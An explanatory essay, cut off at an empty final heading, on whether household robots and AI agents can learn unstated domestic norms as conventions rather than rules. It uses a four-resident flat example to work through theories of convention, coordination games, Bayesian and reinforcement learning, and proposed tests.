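# Can AI agents learn unstated household norms as conventions rather than rules?

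## What unstated household norms are and what an agent has to work with

People who share a home follow many arrangements that none of them has ever put into words, such as how late music may play and whose shelf is whose. An *unstated norm* is a standard that a group uses to judge whether behaviour is acceptable, and the group reacts when someone breaches it, but nobody has spelled it out for newcomers, and often the members have not spelled it out for themselves. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026), writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, count households among the groups that can have their own standards. They argue that when those standards are wholly implicit, an outsider can find them only by watching or asking members. Robots and software assistants for the home are outsiders in this position. They might learn the standards as fixed instructions, or as conventions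 that last only while the residents expect one another to follow them.

Take a flat with four residents, Ines, Ruth, Tomas and Dev. A household robot arrives that can fetch, tidy and run the appliances. It has no list of house rules, and the flat has four arrangements that nobody mentions:

- Pans may soak in the sink overnight.
- Nobody starts the washing machine after ten in the evening.
- Nobody but Ruth uses Ruth's kitchen knife.
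- A closed bedroom door means do not knock.

The robot would notice four regularities after a few weeks of watching. They differ in kind, and the robot will need to know which kind each one is.

### Habit, preference, rule, norm and convention

A *habit* is something a person does regardless of what the others do. In *Diagnosing Norms*, a chapter of her book *Norms in the Wild*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives the example of umbrellas. People put them up because it is raining, and would do so even if nobody else did. Soaking pans starts out as a habit. Burnt rice comes off more easily after a night in water, and each of the four would soak a pan even if they lived alone.

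But there is also a norm at the sink. Ines sighs when Dev leaves a plate there overnight, but not when he leaves a pan. A robot that reproached him for the pan would have misunderstood the norm, because permissions are as much a part of a group's norms as bans are. In *Reading the Room*, a study of how language models pick up a community's norms, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) point out that groups class almost every behaviour as acceptable or not, so being free to choose one's books is itself a norm.

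*EgoAsk* (2026), a study of how people can teach household robots about their belongings, separates who owns an object, which norms govern how a robot may handle it, and where the owner likes to keep it. Ruth owns the knife, she wants it on the magnetic strip, and the other residents would think badly of anyone who took it without asking. Only their disapproval makes this a norm. It can look like Ruth's preference alone, because her permission is enough for Dev to use the knife. But the same norm covers Tomas's bicycle, so a robot that had learned only "do not touch this knife" would have missed most of it.

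An agent can also easily infer a habit or preference that doesn't exist. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that puts a simulated robot through weeks of household life, requires at least two observations before something counts as a routine, and fails a robot that treats a single observation as a habit.

A *rule* here is an instruction with a fixed content: do X in situation S. An agent can follow it without regard to what anyone else does or expects. Nobody in the flat has stated its norms, but if Ines taped a card to the washing machine reading "no washing after ten", the robot would have a rule. Current models follow stated rules well. Kim and colleagues gave seven models the stated customs of a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year, and then reversed the customs so that, for example, children ate before their elders. Models acted correctly under the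 original customs in 57 cases, and in 56 of those they also acted correctly under the reversed ones. The test covered only eleven episodes and one family, but it suggests that models can follow a stated norm largely regardless of its content.

The laundry arrangement is a *norm* because people react when someone breaches it. Southwood and Eriksson (2011), in *Norms and Conventions*, take this point from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A whole population may drink tea at breakfast without a rule requiring it, whereas chess players treat the moves of the queen as a standard and criticise anyone who departs from it. A *sanction* is any reaction that marks behaviour as unacceptable, from a frown or a silence to a reprimand or exclusion from the group.

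The closed door is the clearest *convention* of the four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarizes David Lewis's classic definition as an arbitrary and self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. The closed door is arbitrary because a sock on the handle would work as well, and in the flat downstairs a closed door may mean only that the heating is on. It is self-perpetuating because Ruth shuts her door to be left alone, expecting the others to read it that way, and they leave her alone because they expect her to mean it.

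The laundry example is hard to classify. The demand for quiet at night isn't arbitrary, because a running washing machine disturbs sleep, but the exact hour is, since half past ten would have worked too. For this kind of reason, some philosophers treat being conventional as a matter of degree. According to the encyclopedia, Cailin O'Connor expects almost everything to be at least a little conventional. There may also be no social arrangement here at all, since four people who happen to be in bed by ten won't start a wash at eleven, whether or not a norm exists.

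Counting late washes won't show whether the flat has a norm against them, because norms and conventions can each exist without the other. As an example of a convention without a norm, Southwood and Eriksson imagine friends who have lunch at the same inn every Friday, each coming because the others do, and who would hate to feel obliged. They also imagine a country with a norm that hardly anyone follows, where people sincerely condemn urinating in swimming pools but do it all the time. The flat could easily be similar, with all four residents disapproving of late washing but doing it when they run out of socks.

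Bicchieri warns that a custom and a practice based on expectations may look identical to an observer. She suggests asking people what they would do if most of the others behaved differently, though she admits this is imprecise. An agent can't tell from the machine's logs whether Ines would still stop at ten if the other three washed at midnight.

### When the household changes

Suppose two robots have each spent a year in a copy of this flat. One has stored four rules, while the other has stored what sustains each arrangement. As long as nothing changes, nobody could tell them apart from their behavior.

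Then Ruth moves out and leaves the knife behind as a present. The rule-follower still refuses to slice bread with it. The other robot drops the ban because Ruth, who wanted it, has gone, but it keeps the general norm about belongings for whatever the next tenant brings. That tenant, Oskar, shuts his door against the draught and wonders why nobody ever knocks. The closed door worked as a signal because all four residents read it the same way, and for now Oskar doesn't. A robot with a parcel for him therefore has some reason to ask what his closed door means, but the rule-follower just leaves the parcel in the hall.

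A year later Ines has a baby, who goes to sleep at seven and wakes at three. Within a month the residents keep the washing machine off in the early evening and run it in the small hours, when everyone is awake anyway. The rule-following agent still starts a wash at eight in the evening, while the baby is asleep, and refuses Ines's request for one at three in the morning.

How quickly the better robot should adapt is less obvious. When a pattern depends on mutual expectation, changing first doesn't help. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967, and Bicchieri attributes the smooth change to everyone expecting everyone else to switch. A driver who switched a day early would have met traffic head-on. Noise beside a cot is different because the reason for quiet changed the day the baby came home. A robot that kept the machine off at eight that first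 evening would have been right, even though no new pattern existed yet. The robot therefore has to distinguish the reason for the laundry arrangement from the agreed hour.

*How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (Wang and Srivastava, 2026) produces a small version of the problem in simulated homes. A resident falls ill for ten days, and their things move. A glass, for instance, becomes more likely to be on the nightstand than in the kitchen. A language model keeps written notes on the home and revises them every night. A week after the resident had recovered, the notes held 426 entries that placed an object in a room it had moved to during the illness. None mentioned the illness, and most gave a time of day or "always". When the researchers told one of the note-writing systems the cause in advance, it correctly predicted where the resident's things would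 go, but in seven of eight runs a later revision deleted the cause. The study tests habits rather than norms, since nobody disapproves of where the glass is. I still expect the same problem with norms, because the notes recorded what happened but not what it depended on.

### What the agent can observe

The robot has four sources: what the residents do, how they react to one another and to it, what they say, and the state they leave the rooms in.

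An agent can observe plenty of behaviour, but if everybody respects a prohibition, it has no violations to observe. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) notes that methods that learn from violations work badly, or not at all, where people mostly comply, so the learner has to draw on compliant behaviour instead. In the flat, for example, Tomas might come home at eleven with muddy kit, glance at the washing machine and leave the kit in a bucket. His choice makes sense if something is keeping him from using the machine, which would be easier.

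Sanctions carry more information, and the robot can learn from those that fall on others as well as from its own. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the situation to a first day on the staff of a care home, where nobody has written down who may change the television channel and the new colleague learns from corrections and disapproving looks. In the paper's simulation, a red cross appears at once over anyone who breaks the hidden norm. Sanctions in a home are less clear. Wynn and colleagues note that people mostly sanction by silence, avoidance or withdrawn cooperation, which does not reveal what the offence was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) adds gossip, which the offender may never hear. Suppose Dev starts a wash at twenty past ten at night and Ines is short with him at breakfast. The robot has to work out whether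 she is reacting to the wash, when Dev also left a plate in the sink that night and Ines slept badly.

People rarely state a norm outright. Someone who says "That's Ruth's" hasn't said whether others may borrow the thing if they ask. The robot can and should ask questions, but people's answers can differ from what they do, as with the socks.

The rooms themselves also offer evidence of norms. For *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) built 550 simulated scenes in which the evidence for an unstated norm is in plain view: a used dish, a private room, somebody's belongings. Without any hint about norms, the models they tested reached the goal in 67.4 per cent of cases and kept to the norm in 24.7 per cent. The norms in those scenes are widely shared, such as washing a dish after use. A pan full of water in the sink at midnight looks much like a breach of that norm, but in this flat it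 is fine. To know that, the robot needs to have noticed that pans stood there on other nights and nobody minded, because the sink alone doesn't show it.

### Three ways for a machine to learn from it

*Norm inference* means using such evidence to work out which norms are in force. Researchers have built machines that do this in three main ways, which can be combined.

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Li and colleagues write the newcomer's reward as

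R = R_task − λω

where R_task is what it earns for getting on with its job, ω is 1 if its last move drew a sanction and 0 if not, and λ sets how much a sanction hurts. The method needs a great many trials. They trained a separate learner for each norm, for a million steps. A home that sees one late wash a month cannot supply that, and the residents would not put up with it.

Learning from other people's sanctions eases the problem somewhat. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) trained a component of each agent on every sanction in the group, so that it could classify behaviour as approved or disapproved. They also gave the agents a motive to punish as the group does. With a similar design, the robot could learn from Dev's bad breakfast and would then tend to leave the machine alone at night. Whether that tendency would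 change when the residents' habits did depends on whether its training included residents who changed their ways.

*Bayesian inference* gives each hypothesis in a list a probability, then raises or lowers it according to how well the hypothesis predicted what happened. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) use it to let a newcomer work out the norms of more experienced agents by watching them.

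This example uses invented numbers. The robot starts with a 10 per cent probability that the household has a norm against starting a wash after ten at night. It assumes that 30 per cent of washes would start after ten without the norm, and 2 per cent with it. An earlier wash is then 0.98/0.70 = 1.4 times as likely if the norm exists. Ten of those in a row multiply the odds by 1.4^10, about 29, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into roughly 3.2 to 1, or 76 per cent. Then Dev starts a wash at eleven. The robot assumes that a late wash draws a complaint half the time if there is a norm and once in a hundred times if there isn't. A complaint, which is stronger evidence than the ten early washes together, would raise the probability to 91 per cent, and silence would lower it to about 10 per cent.

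The arithmetic can only compare hypotheses that are on the list. "They are all asleep by ten" predicts the ten early washes at least as well as the norm does, and the robot needs evidence like the complaint to tell the two apart. It is harder to distinguish "no washing after ten", which is a rule, from "no washing after ten as long as the others keep to it", which is much closer to a convention. Both predict exactly the same events until somebody stops keeping to the norm, so the robot could watch for a year without a violation and have no reason to prefer either.

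A *language-model agent* is a program in which a large language model, trained on enormous amounts of text, chooses actions step by step based on what it observes. It needs no further training in the flat. The program gives the model a description of recent events, and the model's next choice depends on that description. In Li and colleagues' set-up, the description contains the last ten steps and a lasting record of the violations seen so far. After each step, the model writes down its current guess at the norm and how confident it is. The learning period is 200 steps, compared with the million for reinforcement learning.

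Such an agent can manage with so little because it already knows a lot about how people live. It can guess why a glass is standing by a bed, or why someone might want quiet at eleven. The same knowledge can also mislead it. It has probably read far more advice about washing up before bed than about leaving pans to soak, and only what it has seen in this kitchen can correct that bias.

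## What theories of convention say a newcomer must learn

A robot that has watched the bedroom doors for a month has a record of who knocked and who didn't. Philosophers disagree about what else has to be true before such a pattern counts as a convention, and most of them start from David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). Lewis wanted to explain how a group can share an arrangement that nobody ever agreed on. The people in the flat, for example, never met to decide when to knock. Language is a harder case, because people would have needed it to agree on what words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that elders who could not yet speak can hardly have met to agree on the word for cow.

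### Lewis's definition

Lewis's final version, which Southwood and Eriksson reproduce, has "almost" in nearly every line, so a few lapses don't destroy a convention. Take a group of people and a situation that keeps recurring. A regularity in their behaviour is a convention if five conditions hold in almost every instance:

1. Almost everyone conforms. Residents who want to be alone shut their doors, and the others don't knock.
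2. Almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform. Ruth shuts her door because she expects the others to leave her in peace.
3. Almost everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Nobody in the flat gains from a misread door.
4. Almost everyone wants any further person to conform, given that almost everyone does. The other three want Dev to read doors as they do.
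5. Almost everyone would want any further person to conform to some incompatible alternative, if almost everyone conformed to that instead. In a flat that used socks on door handles, they would want Dev to use socks.

The robot's records are direct evidence only of whether people conform. The other conditions concern what the residents expect and want, including what they would want in a hypothetical flat.

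Lewis also required all of this to be *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* credits Lewis with the first full philosophical analysis of the idea. Under this requirement, a robot could work out the door arrangement without telling Ruth and still not be a party to it. Until Ruth knows that the robot knows, she has to hang up a note as well as shut the door. Some critics find the endless levels of knowledge too demanding, and Southwood and Eriksson leave open whether a convention needs them. Two levels would probably be enough for delivering parcels, with the robot knowing what a shut door means and Ruth knowing that it knows.

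### A coordination game

A small game shows why expectations matter. Dev wants to be left alone, and the robot has a parcel for him. The signal for "do not knock" could be a shut door (arrangement A) or a sock on the handle (arrangement B). Shutting the door is less trouble, so matching on A is worth 3 to each of them and matching on B is worth 2. If they use different arrangements, the robot knocks at the wrong moment and both get 0.

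| | Robot reads doors (A) | Robot reads socks (B) |
|---|---|---|
| **Dev uses his door (A)** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Dev uses a sock (B)** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let p be the probability, as the robot sees it, that Dev uses his door. Reading doors then earns 3p on average, and reading socks earns 2(1 − p). Doors are the better choice when

3p > 2(1 − p), that is, when p > 0.4.

If the robot puts p at 0.3, reading doors has an expected value of 0.9 and reading socks has an expected value of 1.4, so it should read socks, even though everyone would be better off with doors.

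Both matching outcomes are *equilibria*, meaning that nobody gains by switching alone. If the flat uses socks, a resident who switches to doors sees their payoff drop from 2 to 0, however good the reasons for switching. If the robot has to use one reading for all four bedrooms, it should read socks when one of the four residents uses doors (p = 0.25) and doors when two do (p = 0.5).

A robot that has stored "a shut door means do not knock" as a rule does perfectly well while all the residents use doors as the signal. Once they have all switched to socks, the robot's payoff is zero. The payoff structure is the same, and only what the residents do and expect has changed.

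### Precedent and what stands out

The game has two good solutions, and two strangers can't tell from the payoffs which one the other will pick. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a friend in New York if the two could not talk beforehand. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station. Lewis called such an option *salient*, meaning that it stands out from the rest. In Lewis's account, a group first reaches an arrangement by chance, by agreement or because it is salient. Each repetition then adds a *precedent*, which makes the arrangement more salient, until everyone expects everyone else to follow it.

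The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two serious objections to Lewis's idea that people coordinate by salience, the way one option stands out from the rest. Margaret Gilbert argues that an option's salience gives nobody a reason to choose it unless they can assume the others will too. Brian Skyrms argues that salience isn't needed, because simple models of evolving populations settle on signalling conventions by chance. Robert Sugden has defended Lewis's idea. Any learner that relies on the past needs some sense of which patterns will continue, and to coordinate with others, its sense must roughly match theirs.

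Sugden's point raises a problem for a robot. Ruth may count a door as shut when she has pulled it to without latching it, because it looks shut to her. A robot whose sensor reports only latched or unlatched would group those evenings with the ones when the door was wide open. Even with a perfect record of the precedents, it could infer the wrong pattern from them.

### Borrowed knives and unimagined alternatives

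The norm about Ruth's kitchen knife doesn't fit Lewis's definition of a convention. Suppose that having the knife to oneself is worth 2, sharing it is worth 1 each, going without is worth 0, and a quarrel is worth −1 to each person. Ruth insists on her claim and Dev gives way, and the roles reverse when Dev is the owner. Ruth would drop from 2 to 1 if she gave way too, and Dev would drop from 0 to −1 if he insisted too. Neither gains by changing alone, so the pattern is an equilibrium. But Dev would be better off if Ruth gave way too, so he does not want her to conform.

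Sugden uses a game of this kind to argue that respect for possessions is still a convention. He and Peter Vanderschraaf would keep most of Lewis's definition but drop the condition that people want one another to conform. Dropping it seems right for a household, where residents' interests often conflict. It also means the robot shouldn't assume that everyone is equally happy with an arrangement just because everyone follows it.

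The requirement of an alternative also has critics. Seumas Miller argues that the alternative to a convention need not itself be a convention. In his example, hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, but each can catch a hare alone. Hunting stag seems a possible convention, but hunting hares doesn't, because a hare hunter has no reason to care what the others hunt.

Tyler Burge agrees that a convention must have an alternative but denies that people need to know of one. He imagines an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. Burge argues that their language is still conventional because they could have learned another that served the same purposes with similar effort. Likewise, Ines may never have imagined a flat that used socks on the door handles instead, so the robot can't find out whether the door arrangement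 is a convention just by asking her what else would work.

### Expectation and obligation

Lewis's five conditions don't include anything about what people *ought* to do, which Gilbert considers a serious omission. She points to a circle of friends who still hold that one should send a note after a dinner party, though few of them do. Her account starts from *joint commitment*. Unlike strangers who share a seat on a train, two people travelling together have made it plain that they are committed to doing so, and each may hold the other responsible for not getting lost in the crowd. For Gilbert, a convention is a principle that people have jointly accepted in this way.

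Lewis anticipated this complaint and argued that conventions tend to become norms. If others expect and prefer that I conform, and I would prefer it too, then I have reason to conform, and they will think badly of me if I don't. Gilbert replies that a tendency isn't enough, since rational people could keep up a Lewisian convention without ever enforcing it. She later allowed that Lewis's account may fit some social phenomena and hers others.

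Southwood and Eriksson think conventions and norms should be kept distinct. On their account, a convention lasts only while people follow it and want to do what others do, whereas a norm depends only on people accepting that they must do as it requires. They also think that conventions help people coordinate, while norms make people accountable to one another.

Southwood and Eriksson consider a defence of the view that norms are conventions. People often break the norm against urinating in swimming pools, but perhaps the norm is really "disapprove of those who urinate in them", which people do follow. Southwood and Eriksson reply that this misidentifies what people mind, which is the urinating itself. That is the only reason people would object to someone who didn't disapprove of it.

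The same paper points out that a norm can rest partly on a mistaken belief about custom. Oxford dons hold that one must pass the port to the left partly because that is what dons do, but they could be wrong about what dons do nowadays. Similarly, "we don't wash late here" could express a norm in the flat even if people there do wash late.

Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), ties norms more closely to expectations. She holds that a social norm exists when enough people know of a rule and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it (an *empirical expectation*) and that enough others think they ought to follow it and may punish them if they don't (a *normative expectation*). A convention like the closed door needs only the empirical expectation. Bicchieri also developed survey methods for measuring both kinds of expectation.

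Her theory has a mathematical side that suits the laundry. Suppose that a quiet night is worth 2 to both Dev and Ines. If one of them washes late while the other keeps quiet, the washer gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both wash late, each gets 1. On these payoffs, Dev does better by washing late whatever Ines does. In a simplified form of Bicchieri's formula, Dev's overall satisfaction is

U = π − kL

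where π is his own payoff, L is the loss that his breach causes to someone who is keeping to the norm, and k is how much he cares about the norm. Washing late while Ines keeps quiet costs her 2, so it gives Dev 3 − 2k. If k is above 0.5, that is less than the 2 he gets by keeping quiet. If Ines washes late herself, she isn't keeping to the norm, L is 0, and Dev may as well wash too. The norm has turned a conflict into a coordination game with two equilibria, everyone quiet or everyone washing.

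Southwood and Eriksson object that wanting to do something if others do it isn't the same as accepting that one must. A closeted lesbian may want to come out if others do, without thinking that anyone has a duty to. This is a good objection to treating conditional preference as the whole of a norm, but Bicchieri's theory still helps predict when people will comply. Her theory predicts that Dev would start washing late if it became common, while Southwood and Eriksson's account allows that Ines might still disapprove. The robot needs to keep track of both compliance and disapproval.

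The philosophers Francesco Guala and Frank Hindriks combine rules and conventions by describing institutions as *rules in equilibrium*. A rule states what each person is to do, and people have reason to follow it because the others do. Guala and Hindriks draw on the idea of a *correlated equilibrium*, in which people base their choices on a signal that all of them can see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two friends who prefer different restaurants but would rather eat together than apart. Each values their favourite at 2, the other restaurant at 1 and eating apart at 0. In equilibrium, each averages 2/3 if they randomise separately and 3/2 if both follow the same coin toss. In the flat, the shared signal could be a list on the fridge or whose basket is nearest the washing machine.

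On the rules-in-equilibrium view, "no knocking when the door is shut" is a good rule, and writing it down does no harm. But a robot that stores only the sentence lacks the equilibrium, which gives people a reason to follow the rule. This view explains the door norm well, but it explains a widely broken norm less well, because people still disapprove of violations even though following the rule is not an equilibrium of their behavior.

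### Many rules fit the same evenings

Suppose the robot describes each evening by five yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is a weekend and whether anyone is asleep. That makes 32 kinds of evening, and a complete rule about late washing has to allow or forbid it on each. If the robot has good evidence about only 12 of them, a rule could go either way on the other 20, so 2^20, or 1,048,576, different rules fit everything it has seen.

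Most of those rules are silly, and a sensible learner would prefer the simple ones. But Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein presents a deeper version of the problem. Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and now works out 68 + 57, which should be 125. All their past sums also fit "quaddition", which gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Kripke's sceptic argues that nothing about the person's past, including what they had in mind, shows that they meant addition.

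This limits how far asking can help. Ines can tell the robot that nobody washes after ten, but she may never have considered a machine with a silent mode, so she may not have an answer for that case. If she gave more detailed instructions, the robot would still have to work out how to apply them to new cases. The philosopher Lo Presti notes that Wittgenstein and Gilbert Ryle both used this kind of regress to argue that knowing how to act correctly isn't the same as knowing that certain rules apply.

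Extrapolating from past behavior raises a further problem when people have to coordinate. A scientist who extrapolates wrongly can find out from the next observation, but two housemates can extrapolate differently, each consistently with the past, and fail to coordinate. In Sugden's example, a partner who has always chosen one option might be following the pattern "always this one" or "this one until Friday, then the other". The robot needs to learn which continuation the residents will find obvious.

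Knowing the purpose of an arrangement helps a newcomer judge when it applies and what else it covers. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, argue that norms have a "spirit" that rigid interpretation tends to miss, and that a robot sometimes needs to make this spirit explicit to do the right thing. They consider reinforcement learning and other purely data-driven methods inadequate for a robot dealing with people in real time, and propose combining learning from data with common-sense inference. If the quiet hour exists so that people can sleep, it isn't needed on a night when everyone else is away. The same purpose is a reason not to vacuum at eleven, even if the rule mentions only the washing machine.

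But the robot also has to infer the purpose. The residents might avoid late washing because of sleep, a complaint from downstairs or a worry about leaks while nobody is awake. On most evenings, all three explanations imply that the robot shouldn't wash late, but they differ on whether it may do so when the flat is empty. Still, they reduce a million rules to a handful of candidates, few enough for the robot to ask about. The residents may not know the answer, because, as Burge points out, people often grow up following a practice without knowing what it is for.

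### Norms without payoffs

Nearly every account so far has relied on what people want. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) try to do without that. They model a person as something like a large language model with a memory. The person acts by *predictive pattern completion*, producing the most likely continuation of the present situation given their memories and everything they have absorbed from their culture. In effect, the person asks how someone like them would behave in a similar situation.

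In their example, Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana on the table. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she probably eats the banana. The model doesn't assign a number to how much she values apples or Bob.

Conventions, in this theory, are patterns that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent, an idea the paper takes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. The paper defines sensitivity to convention by what happens when a fraction f of an agent's memories of what people did in some situation is replaced with memories of people doing something else. The agent is *convention-sensitive* in that situation if replacing all the memories makes the old action less likely and the new one more likely, and if the new action becomes steadily more likely as f rises. An experimenter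 could give the household robot forty remembered evenings on which nobody knocked at a shut door, rewrite ten of them so that someone knocked, then twenty, then all forty, and see whether the robot becomes more likely to knock, which a robot with a fixed ban on knocking would not.

The agent likewise treats a sanction, such as a frown, as information that makes some continuations less likely, rather than as a penalty to weigh up. This explains how Tomas can learn from a frown at Dev. On this definition, a norm exists where a widely shared convention of sanctioning encourages a behaviour or discourages its opposite. The swimming pool then counts as having a norm, since people reliably condemn the offence. Southwood and Eriksson could still reply that the condemning isn't what people care about.

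Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory is simpler than its rivals because it needs one mechanism, while theories of rational choice need a drive to maximise something and a list of what each person values. The gain in simplicity is smaller than it looks, because although a modeller no longer has to choose the payoffs, everything they used to explain now depends on what the network learned in training. The claim most relevant to this report, that newcomers will adopt the norms of the group they join, is a conjecture in the paper.

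Leibo and colleagues distinguish norms that people can put into words, which are stored in memory when new, from norms that long repetition has built into the network. When the two conflict, the built-in norms usually override the others. The researchers compare this with language models, where changing the network's weights shapes behaviour more reliably than putting an instruction in the prompt. If they are right, a robot's general tendency to wash up before bed could override its note that pans may soak overnight in this flat.

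The theory also has an acknowledged limit, since it is aimed mainly at how people behave with strangers they may never meet again. According to a footnote in the paper, accounts based on repeated dealings between familiar partners may be especially useful for friends, co-workers and families. Under the theory's definitions, most of what happens in the flat is not a norm, because a norm requires sanctioning that is conventional across a large group of mostly strangers.

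*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) argues that what is appropriate among family and friends depends on the particular history between them. If you bought the last round in the pub, it is my turn. Two friends can trade insults that would offend anyone else. One person acting alone can also change what is appropriate, for instance by betraying a friend, whereas norms among strangers change only when many people act together.

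A household robot therefore needs to remember who did what to whom, as well as what people do in general. Whether Dev may leave a plate for Ines to wash could depend on who washed up yesterday. The robot's own conduct also becomes part of the evidence, because it is one of only five who use the hall, whereas one more pedestrian in a city hardly affects the custom. Still, a flat seems to fall somewhere between a friendship and a public, because four people are enough for some of the ways norms work among strangers. If Tomas frowns when Dev takes Ruth's knife, he is enforcing the arrangement as a third party, which the 2024 paper treats as the distinguishing feature of a norm.

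### Five tests

The five tests below assess whether an agent has learned an arrangement as a convention. They draw on the theories above, but the set is this reference's own.

*Conditionality* means that the agent's compliance depends on what it expects of others. Lewis and Bicchieri both make this central. In the game, a robot passes if it switches from reading doors to reading socks when p falls below 0.4. An experimenter should vary the two kinds of expectation separately. If the residents start washing late but still think it wrong, the robot has learned that the practice has weakened, but not that Ines will no longer mind.

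An agent passes the *alternatives* test if it knows that another arrangement would also have worked. If a shut door in the flat downstairs means that the heating is on, the agent should treat this as a different convention, not a mistake. This is the most debatable of the five tests, since Burge's islanders would fail it and still have a conventional language. But a robot meets more households than most people do, and if it thinks its first household's ways are the only possible ones, it will offend people in the second.

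For *exceptions*, the agent has to recognise when an arrangement's purpose means that it doesn't apply. A robot passes if it both runs the machine at midnight in an empty flat and keeps the vacuum cleaner off at eleven when people are asleep. If it does only the first, it might just be quick to drop rules.

*Change* means following the practice as it shifts, and how quickly the robot does so matters. Suppose the flat uses doors for 100 nights and then everyone switches to socks. In fictitious play, a standard model of learning in game theory, each player chooses the best reply to the whole record of what others have done. A robot that learned this way would keep reading doors until their share of the record fell below 0.4, which takes just over 150 nights. A robot that remembered only the last 20 nights would switch after 13. But if the residents used socks for two weeks only because decorators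 had taken the doors away, the robot with the short memory would switch, and then misread the doors for nine nights after they came back. A robot that understood what the decorators were doing could be right on the first day of both changes.

*Participation* means reacting fittingly when someone, including oneself, breaks a norm. The idea comes from accounts that treat norms as a matter of accountability. Testini observes that social norms exist only where people recognise them, but that guilt and blame can be fitting when someone breaks one, even a norm within a family or a friendship. Reactions also help to keep norms going. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2025) describe how people on escalators create or maintain the norm about where to stand by tutting at anyone who blocks the way.

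A robot needn't feel guilt to pass. If it has knocked at the wrong door, it can apologise and stop doing it. When somebody else breaks a convention, it should often not react at all. *Robot Rulez!?*, a paper on robots in social practices, distinguishes loose practices from rigid ones and warns that robots may make the loose ones too rigid. If the robot remarked on every late wash, it could turn a relaxed understanding into a rule that none of the four wanted.

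An agent could pass all five tests by following a sufficiently elaborate instruction, such as "Do whatever the residents expect of one another, unless the purpose is absent, and apologise when you get it wrong." But the content of that instruction isn't fixed, so it isn't a rule in the sense that matters here. To follow it, the robot has to find out what the residents expect and what the arrangement is for. An agent that can do that has learned what the tests are meant to detect, whatever form the knowledge takes inside it.

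The sceptic could instead propose a rule that lists every case in advance. Each of the four residents may or may not keep to the laundry arrangement, and may or may not think that others should, which makes 2^8 = 256 combinations. With the 32 kinds of evening from before, the list needs 8,192 entries for the laundry alone, and it doesn't cover a household with a fifth resident. An experimenter can detect such a list by testing the robot on combinations it has never met. No finite set of trials can rule out every possible list, for the same reason that no finite set of evenings can single out one rule. But the residents manage to live together even though they can't rule out such lists in one another either.

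## How researchers find out norms that nobody has stated

Several of these tests concern what the residents expect of one another, so a record of behaviour isn't enough to pass them. Social scientists have faced the same difficulty in studying people. They have observed people at home, broken norms on purpose to see who objects, and designed questions that separate what people think from what they believe others think. A robot could use most of these methods, though researchers designed many of them for groups much larger than four.

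### Watching and interviewing housemates

In *The Household* (2008), the law professor Robert Ellickson describes how people who live together govern themselves with little help from law. The book grew out of his article *Unpacking the Household* (2006), which argues that housemates rarely write contracts and mostly exchange favours. One person cooks unasked, another takes the bins out, and if this works they come to expect it of each other. Ellickson calls the resulting practices "customs of the household" and compares them to the customs of medieval English manors, which also varied from manor to manor.

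On this account, each housemate keeps a rough mental tally of who has done what. Someone who feels they have done more than their share starts with gentle reminders, moves on to caustic comments, then conspicuously stops doing their usual chores, and finally threatens to leave or does. Knowing this sequence could help a robot connect a reminder about plates in March with a refusal to cook in May, since both may come from the same grievance. But housemates deal with each other in many ways at once, so retaliation over one thing can appear somewhere else, and a robot that looks for the cause only there will miss it. Ellickson, for example, imagines a court ordering a student to compensate a housemate for neglected chores, and the student becoming surlier at dinner.

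Ellickson also found that 55 of 65 secular communes and similar communities reported making all their decisions by consensus. In such groups, someone typically announces that everyone seems to agree, and that settles the matter unless a member objects. Anyone who holds out may become the subject of gossip, so silence shows only that nobody thought objecting was worth the trouble.

Ellickson worked mainly from historical and statistical sources, not from interviews in homes. His article explains well how household customs could arise, but a newcomer can't learn from it which customs a particular flat has. Economists also explain the same behaviour in other ways. Pollak, in *Bargaining Around the Hearth*, compares Ellickson's claims with four models of bargaining between household members. If Dev isn't on the lease and can't afford to move, he may do most of the washing-up because he is in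 a weak position, and an observer could easily mistake this for a custom.

Differences in tolerance for mess are another source of confusion. The communication researchers Jess Alberts, Sarah Tracy and Angela Trethewey propose that people have different thresholds for how much disorder they see before they act. Suppose two plates go into the sink every evening, and Ines washes up when she sees three or more, while Dev waits for eight. Ines washes up every second evening, so the pile never reaches Dev's threshold. A robot could watch for a year and conclude that washing up is Ines's job, even though Dev would do it on the fourth evening if she went away. The two may also disagree about whether Dev owes Ines a favour, because she thinks she has done him one, while he never saw a problem.

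Interviews can reveal the reasons for a norm and its history. Ines might explain that the quiet hour dates from a winter when Ruth worked early shifts, which the robot could not have observed. But interviewers have to know what to ask about. According to Ellickson, new housemates commonly discuss rooms, chores and bills, and people who are close leave much of the rest to informal give and take. Residents are least likely to tell an interviewer about arrangements they never discussed with each other.

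### Breaking a norm on purpose

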